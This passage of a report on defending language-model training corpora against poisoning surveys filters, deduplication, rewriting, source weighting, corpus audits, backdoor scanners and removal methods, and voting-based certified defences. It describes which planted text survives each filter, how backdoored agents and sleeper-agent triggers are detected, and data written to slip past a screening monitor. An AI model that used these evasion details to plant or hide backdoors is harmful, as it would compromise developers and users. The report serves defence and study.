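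Neither measure affects attackers who own their websites. To defend against them, a developer would need to know who runs a site, how long it has existed and whether it has recently changed hands. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has a principled way to decide which domains to trust. A new site may belong to a propagandist or to someone who has just started a business.

Comparing copies of the same page from different crawls gives some of this information. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as riskier when new comments have appeared since the last crawl. This is a weak sign by itself, because honest people also leave new comments. Looking across many pages would be more useful, since thousands of unrelated blogs rarely start praising the same brand in the same month. A developer could also keep only comments that are still there in a crawl several months later, which would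 give moderators time to delete malicious ones, though this wouldn't help on abandoned blogs that nobody moderates.

The same comparison could detect an expired domain whose new owner has replaced a school's home page with political news. It would miss a patient site owner who publishes an article once and never changes it. It also can't work for the many pages a crawler is visiting for the first time. Graf's team proposed these measures but did not test them, so it isn't known how many attacks they would catch or how often they would raise false alarms.

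### Duplicate removal

Removing duplicates is one of the defences that lose the least information, because the corpus keeps a copy of everything removed. It also makes a corpus much smaller. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection that fell from 245 billion web pages to 97 billion after the developers deleted exact copies.

Deduplication works well against a network like Pravda that republishes the same articles, although it misses the translations. It doesn't work well against a hundred fake reviews that a language model has worded differently. It also missed the planted comments in Graf's test, because the articles around them differed, so the pages didn't count as copies.

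When there are several copies of a text, Olmo 3 keeps the newest, which is a sensible way to stay up to date. Keeping the oldest would be safer against tampering, because an original usually appears before an altered copy, but it would also preserve mistakes that the publisher has since corrected.

Another approach would treat copying as a sign of quality. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that widely copied text tends to be slightly better, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might trust an image's caption only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop a lone hoaxer, but it would help Pravda, which can put a claim on 88 sites, unless the developer could tell that all 88 belonged to the same network.

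### Quality filters

Strict filtering removes most planted text, but it also removes most other text. What happens to the poison rate depends on both. If a share *s* of planted documents survives, and a share *c* of clean ones, a small poison rate ε becomes roughly

ε × s / c.

At the survival rates Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured, FineWeb's filters would raise Poison Fountain's share of the documents by half, and C4's would more than triple it. DCLM's filters would cut the share by only about half, even though they remove 99.9% of Poison Fountain's text, because they also remove nearly all ordinary pages. The comparison makes the filters look slightly worse than they are, since many of the ordinary pages were removed for not being in English.

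A strict filter seems much more effective if an attack depends on the number of planted documents. An attacker trying to get 250 documents like Poison Fountain's into a corpus would need about 500 in the crawl to get past C4's filters and about 250,000 to get past DCLM's.

Filters stop spam and crude sabotage because these look different from ordinary writing. Iocaine, a trap for crawlers, produces pages that contain only titles, links and other labels. A common set of rules about length, symbols and repetition accepted 36% of these pages, compared with 98% of real web text. More sophisticated classifiers learn the same kind of differences from examples.

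Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier on good and bad examples of text, none of which had been labelled true or false. The good examples came from chatbot conversations and from simple explanations that people had written on Reddit. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web pages.

The classifier's design also makes it insensitive to single facts. It uses fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists and calculates a score from the average. In simplified form,

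score = σ(w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n),

where each v is the list for one word, n is the number of words, w contains the weights learned from the examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a 1,000-word article about satellites gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of 6,371. Only one of the thousand terms in the average changes, so the score hardly moves. A page of spam has unusual words throughout, so its score changes a lot.

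In one of Graf's tests, a page with a planted comment stating that there is no gravity in Australia still passed, with a score nearly 300 times the minimum for its topic. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style would change the decision of another popular classifier, FineWeb-Edu, from reject to accept for about 7% of documents. The same classifier gave Poison Fountain's text a higher average score than ordinary text from FineWeb.

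A filter that removes unpredictable text would work no better against Poison Fountain than against marketers' planted snippets, because Zhang and Jiang's team found that a language model could predict Poison Fountain's text more easily than real web text. DCLM's classifier was more effective. That classifier and the removal of near-copies were the only steps that rejected any pages from a blogger's home-made trap.

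Even this protection may shrink as training runs grow. In the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, DCLM's full filtering procedure kept only 2.1% of the tokens. Small models learned more from the filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered pool. The paper estimates that training on all of a 240-trillion-token pool would become worthwhile at about 10³⁰ calculations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run it cites. If the estimate is right, developers will have a growing commercial reason to loosen their filters, which would let in more planted text. The paper warns that false text that looks like good writing could still do harm.

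Some developers have started to check pages for factual accuracy, which the model that scores pages for JoyAI rates along with grammar and depth. JoyAI's developers say that strict filtering made training more efficient, but this doesn't show how many planted falsehoods the ratings catch. Checking need not be prohibitively expensive. At an assumed price of five cents per million tokens, having a language model read the 8.14 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's web pool would cost about $400,000, while Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million.

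Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. The models used to find Poison Fountain's errors often disagreed with human judges, even though plenty of reliable text exists on the subjects of those errors. A checker has even less text to check a claim against when the claim is about an obscure village or an event from last week. If it rejected everything it couldn't confirm, it would remove much of the local news.

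Screening for harmful content is not enough, because it can miss both false facts and harmful data written to pass it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of models trained on false facts, ran two such screens over its training text. They flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any set of false facts, but between 76% and 99% of examples of bad medical and risky financial advice. The screens worked as intended, since a false date isn't dangerous in the way bad medical advice is. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that training data written to pass a screening monitor could still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers didn't want.

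### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. They took pages that had already passed every filter, added one of four kinds of poison to each (257 to 310 pages per kind), and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages where it survived |
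|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed the unnatural text because a model asked for good prose will tend to drop a string of random characters. It kept most of the claims about companies because they read like ordinary opinions, which a faithful paraphrase should preserve. The harmful answers also survived on 70% of pages, but mostly without the trigger, so a model trained on them would be less likely to learn the backdoor.

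For every 250 gibberish documents in the final text, an attacker would now need about

250 / 0.012 ≈ 21,000

before rewriting. Someone who wanted 250 documents in favour of Citroën would need only about 380. Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against crude backdoors and a weak one against marketing and propaganda.

Graf's team used only one rewriting model and didn't train anything on its output, so we don't know how the surviving claims would affect a trained model. The claims might even become more persuasive when a language model restates them in an encyclopedic tone. The team also didn't test backdoors that make an agent run a command, and a careful rewriter might copy a command verbatim because changing it would break it. Developers who train on both the original and the rewritten pages would still be training on the poison in the originals.

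The loss of good text is harder to measure with rewriting than with filtering, because rewriting keeps the page but changes its wording. Rewriting can also introduce errors, and a model trained on a corpus written entirely in the style of Wikipedia would learn less about how people talk.

### Giving some sources more weight

Filters can only remove text, so they don't help when a subject has too little reliable text. Developers can instead give the reliable text more weight in training, as they already do for other purposes. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on tests. The mixture they chose had a much higher proportion of science and software than the web does. A developer could also give extra weight to independent reporting in languages where a government controls most of the press.

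Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 articles about a minister in one such language, and that only 50 come from independent newspapers. Using each of those five times would raise their share from 5% to

250 / (250 + 950) ≈ 21%.

Much more repetition would bring little benefit, because models learn less from each additional copy. For this reason, Ettinger's team avoided using any category of text more than about four to seven times. If the developer also used only one in ten of the other articles, the independent share would rise to 250 / (250 + 95), or about 72%. But this would discard 855 articles, some of which may be the only record of a flood or a local election.

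Weighting doesn't help if nobody has written an independent article. A developer would then have to pay for new reporting or translate articles from other languages. Well-covered subjects, by contrast, may not need weighting. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* used a language model to check crawled pages against exam questions on astronomy, biology, medical genetics and world religions. In each subject, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least twelve to one. The case for weighting is therefore strongest in data voids and in languages with a controlled press.

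The main objection is that this gives developers editorial power. They have to decide which newspapers are independent, and a company with users or investors in the country may not be neutral. Well-meant choices can also silence people. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning that careless filters for image datasets are "likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences".

Developers already have much of this power. They make an editorial choice when they treat Reddit explanations as examples of good writing, or when they give science a larger share of the training data than it has on the web. A developer can test whether more science improves a model's answers to science questions, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is fair to a minister.

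Developers could limit the problem by adjusting weights only where a void exists, and by choosing sources according to who controls them and whether critics are free to reply, rather than by what the sources say about the minister. They should also publish the weights, because a company could use the same method to please a government by favouring its newspapers, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect if the weights were secret.

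## Audits, model tests and removing the attacker's reward

Some planted text will pass every filter. Developers and outside researchers can then look for it in the finished corpus or test the model for its effects. They can also try to make planting text less rewarding, so that fewer people do it.

### Searching a corpus and testing what a model remembers

The simplest audit looks for a known campaign. DFRLab could search Common Crawl for Pravda articles because CheckFirst keeps a public record of them. Waight and colleagues searched for shared wording instead of known web addresses, which also finds copies on unrelated sites. Human readers who compared matching documents generally suspected that one was copied from the other, or both from a common source.

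Searching an archive or corpus for known text can prove that the text got in, but not that a model learned anything from it. It works well against propaganda networks, state media and protesters' tools, which publish recognisable material in bulk. It is little use against a marketer's reworded reviews or a spy agency's backdoor, because the auditor doesn't know what to search for.

A completion test checks whether a model has memorised a document by giving it the start to finish. DFRLab used a base model because it thinks post-training hides what a chatbot has memorised. But Waight and colleagues got commercial chatbots to complete some official Chinese phrases, so post-training doesn't hide everything.

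A model may complete a phrase only because the ending is easy to guess, as with "once upon a". Waight and colleagues therefore estimated how predictable their phrases were. The official phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary Chinese comparison phrases, so easy guessing doesn't explain the result. Messing, one of the study's authors, later repeated the test on newer models, which completed both kinds of phrase more often. This suggests that newer models memorise more in general. An increase for the official phrases alone would have suggested more propaganda in the training data.

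If a model can recite a passage, that is strong evidence that it trained on the passage or a copy. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so the test suits campaigns that repeat the same text and will tend to miss a hoaxer's single article.

### Comparing languages and tracing answers

Anyone with a chatbot account can compare its answers in different languages, without access to its weights or training data. In Messing's tests of recent models, the less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its own language tended to favour the government compared with answers in English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This comparison is a good way to notice the influence of state media, but it can't identify the documents responsible or separate their effect from that of decisions made in post-training.

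The comparison can also miss a bias that appears in both languages. Messing ranked nine models by how favourable their answers were to China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both Chinese and English. An auditor who looked only at the gap between DeepSeek's Chinese and English answers would underestimate the bias. Comparing several models in the same language avoids this problem.

Tracing means starting with a suspicious answer and looking for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. The tool keeps an index of the data in alphabetical order, so it can find a phrase by halving the part it has to search about 42 times. It then selects the longest and rarest matching passages and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

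Suppose a model says that 40,000 people worked at the silver mine Zhemao invented. If the answer repeats a sentence from the training data, the tool can find the document containing it and usually the original page's URL. The developer could then remove the document from the next corpus and look for others by the same author.

The tool finds only exact matches, so it would miss the same claim in different words. If thousands of pages call a boot "light and comfortable", the tool shows ten of them at random, and the planted reviews may not be among them. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Methods that estimate cause require too much computation for a corpus of this size.

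Tracing could be especially useful after a break-in that the logs don't explain, because the agent's developer could search the training data for the malicious command. Outsiders can do this only for the few models whose training data is public.

### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

A developer can't find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger, because there are far too many. Detectors look for side effects instead.

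Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that first gets a model to reproduce training data by giving it only the markers that normally open a conversation. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the examples that taught them the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tries pieces of this text as triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it.

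According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed response, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the response varies. It needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a

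0.9¹³ ≈ 25%

chance of passing all 13. This matters to anyone who scans a large public collection. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, that scanner would flag about a hundred clean models for every backdoored one.

A detector's false-alarm rate can also change when people train models differently. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores the changes that further training made to a model's weights, and flags any model that scores higher than the clean ones in a comparison set. In one test, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments at each step. With a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. But for one family of models, the threshold depended on a single clean model.

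In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with one they assume is clean. They train the clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then give both models a wider range of prompts. The clean model hasn't learned the hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

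They tested this on 518 groups of prompts, which the method ranked from most to least suspicious. One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort to devoted Harry Potter fans. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for this backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method produces a list for a person to read, so it has no single false-alarm rate. The researchers made sure that some prompts were close to the triggers, which an auditor looking for an unknown made-up word couldn't do.

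These three detectors are better suited to finding a backdoor added to a finished model than one that came from the web. The method that examines changes to the weights needs a copy from before the poisoning, and a model poisoned in pretraining has no clean earlier version. Haselhorst's method needs a clean model for comparison, but two models trained on the same crawl might share the backdoor and behave alike. Microsoft's scanner needs the model to reproduce the poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in one of their own backdoored models, and a few hundred documents scattered through trillions of tokens may be even harder to recover.

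Defenders can also watch for the backdoor while the model is in use, when the attacker has to supply the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers detected from a backdoored model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Researchers had backdoored these models for the experiments, so the result may not carry over to a real attack.

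### Removing a backdoor

Souly and colleagues suggest that enough further training on clean text may remove some backdoors. DFRLab therefore seems too pessimistic in saying that the only fix for harmful content in a model's weights is to retrain the model completely. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (May 2026), a paper on defences against poisoning, is more cautious than Souly and colleagues, and says it is unknown how to remove backdoors effectively from deployed models.

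*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) reported some success with a surprising method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

The team tried this on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger began to set off the defender's response, so a defender should choose a harmless response. After the agent had learned to ignore the second trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In one version of the method, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

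Several backdoors planted together were harder to remove. Planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, though further training again removed most of the rest. One treated model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger, even though the model no longer acted on it. It isn't clear whether later training could revive the behaviour.

All these backdoors came from training a finished model further. Hu's agent backdoors came from pretraining and survived clean post-training, and Huang's method hasn't been tried on them. A developer who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists can't check that it has been removed. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* says the main option after the scanner flags a model is to discard it, which is much harder for a company that has just spent millions of dollars training the model than for someone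 who downloaded it.

### Guarantees from models that vote

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that up to a certain number of poisoned documents can't change an answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a widely used version. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. Each document is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

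Changing one vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, since the winner loses a vote and a rival gains one. The answer is therefore safe from k poisoned documents if

winner's votes − runner-up's votes ≥ 2k + 1.

If 400 of 500 models vote for one answer and 100 for another, the lead is 300 votes, and 149 poisoned documents can't change the result. The guarantee holds whatever the documents contain and however the attacker chose them.

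Text is harder to protect from poisoning than a single choice, because each word a model writes affects the next. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, offer two kinds of guarantee. The first is that poisoning can't change any word in a passage. The second is only that it can't produce a particular harmful passage, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia. The second is often more useful, since many changes of wording are harmless.

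Researchers split 50,000 examples of an agent using tools among 500 copies of a small model. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different tool. The copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor. Running the copies in parallel would avoid this delay but require many processors.

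Voting also helped against an actual attack. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, an attack involving Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a group of 20 models that voted. In both experiments, voting protected only post-training. If the base model had a backdoor from pretraining, every copy would have it and could vote for the attacker's answer.

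Protecting pretraining would mean splitting the whole corpus. A developer would need at least 501 models, all voting the same way, to guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents. If Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens were divided among them, each model would get about 12 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 600 million parameters, the size of the smallest in Souly's experiments, so the developer would have hundreds of weak models instead of one good one. Giving each model its own 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 3,000 trillion, far more than the 240-trillion-token pool mentioned earlier.

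Training many small models can take less time than training one large one. In an experiment with images, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 small models in 2.9 hours altogether, while one large model took 5.3 hours. But the 16 took 119 seconds to classify a set of test images that the large one classified in 15. A chatbot that used this defence would need the extra computation for every answer.

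Even an affordable version would help only against attacks that need few documents. An attacker might shift a brand preference with 260,000 comments, and guaranteeing that this many comments could not change an answer would take more than half a million models.

### What happened when Google stopped rewarding comment spam

Search engines once rewarded comment spam by counting its links in their rankings. In *Preventing comment spam*, a blog post from January 2005, Google announced that it would give no credit to links with a "nofollow" tag, so that spammers would "get no benefit" from posting them. Hicks (2005) reported in *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam* that Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN and the blog software company Six Apart were supporting the tag too. Wikipedia later adopted it for links to other sites.

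Some people doubted from the start that nofollow would work. Willison (2005), in *rel=“nofollow”*, was optimistic but reported a prediction that spammers would keep spamming in the hope of reaching sites without the tag.

The prediction seems to have been right. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* concluded in 2019 that the tag "did not prevent comment spam". Google had just closed comments on its blog for website owners, where most comments were off-topic or spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) reaches the same conclusion, but one person wrote both articles. Neither article compares the amount of spam before and after 2005, so the tag may have reduced spam or slowed its growth without stopping it.

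Removing the reward wasn't enough, partly because spam cost so little to post. Suppose credit from one link was worth a cent and posting a comment cost a hundredth of a cent. A spammer who posted everywhere would still profit if more than one blog in a hundred lacked the tag. People could also click on tagged links, so the reward never fell to zero.

Unlike the search engines of 2005, AI companies can decide how much weight to give a comment without waiting for millions of blog owners to install anything. But language models have made posting even easier, so a small remaining reward might be enough to keep people doing it.

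### Matching the reward to the motive

For marketers, the equivalent of nofollow would be to discount claims about a brand unless they have support, such as proof that the reviewer bought the product. The boot marketer in the earlier example risked $2,500 for a 30% chance of gaining $20,000 through retrieval. Discounting would have to push that chance below 12.5% to make the campaign unprofitable. If a language model cut the cost of writing the pages from $2,000 to $400, the chance would have to fall below 4.5%.

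The main objection is that honest claims are often unverified too. A new company with a good boot has few reviews, so strict rules would favour famous brands. Marketers would also start to fake whatever counted as proof. Even so, this looks like the most promising measure considered here, because marketers can see when a method stops bringing in customers.

People who poison data because they object to scraping might stop if companies respected their wishes. The makers of *Discourse Poison Fountain* already try to spare crawlers that obey robots.txt. Website owners can also now make more precise requests. A user in the plugin's discussion posted a notice that Cloudflare adds to customers' robots.txt files. It distinguishes between search, use in an AI system's answers and training. By default it allows search and refuses training, and it is worded as a reservation of rights under EU copyright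 law.

A crawler can still ignore the notice, and some do. To honour a refusal fully, a developer would also have to remove copies of the page from older crawls, which may predate the objection. Honouring refusals also removes text from the corpus, including some of the best journalism. Paying for the text would keep it in the corpus and give its owners a reason not to poison it. But paying people because they have threatened to poison the data will encourage more threats, so a developer should pay for useful writing whether or not the writer has protested.

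Pranksters want an audience. Companies can reduce it by correcting false answers quickly, and journalists can help by reporting them without naming the forum that planned the joke or showing the funniest screenshots. Forum members would probably still entertain one another. Limiting coverage could also protect companies from deserved criticism, since an AI system announcing a living president's death is newsworthy. Coverage can help to correct the error too, as it did after the hot-dog story.

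Exposure and sanctions are meant to deter influence operations, but the Pravda network's output barely fell after it faced both, and publicity may even help operators impress their funders. Exposure is more useful for disrupting operations. It gives developers addresses to block, and in the case of the imitation Wikipedias it led a hosting company to act. Evidence that an operation had little effect might discourage its clients, but a detailed account of why it failed could also help the operators improve.

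Criminals who want a backdoor need an agent that can do something valuable without anyone stopping it. A company can require the agent to ask before it runs a program from the internet or sends out a password. If such checks cut the chance that the agent acts unnoticed from 50% to 5%, the criminal in the earlier example would have to steal $10 million instead of $1 million to break even. The checks also limit the damage from prompt injection, but users may approve requests without reading them if an agent asks too often.

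Some attackers won't respond to these incentives. Poison Fountain's operators want to damage AI in general, so neither payment nor a working opt-out would satisfy them. An intelligence service may accept any penalty a company can impose in return for one successful use of a backdoor, and state media mostly aren't targeting models. No one has tested these incentives on people who plant text for language models, so the case for them rests on how spammers, vandals and propagandists have behaved elsewhere.

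### What developers and public bodies have said

Microsoft recommends "defense in depth", which includes securing the process that builds a model, testing the model, and monitoring it in use. It describes its scanner as one component and accepts that no complex system can eliminate every risk. The advice is sensible but includes little about how to choose web text.

Souly's study is more specific, recommending filtering data before training and looking for backdoors afterwards. The AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute carried it out. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Ghitu and Wicker note that OWASP, a security organisation, has ranked poisoning among the five greatest risks to language models. The NIST taxonomy described earlier gives developers a shared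 vocabulary for such attacks.

Attackers can test their text against any filter they can download, so commercial developers have a security argument for keeping their filters secret. But if developers also keep the corpus secret, outsiders can't search it for planted text or trace a suspicious answer to its source. A company could keep its filters secret while letting independent auditors search the finished corpus and publish what they find.
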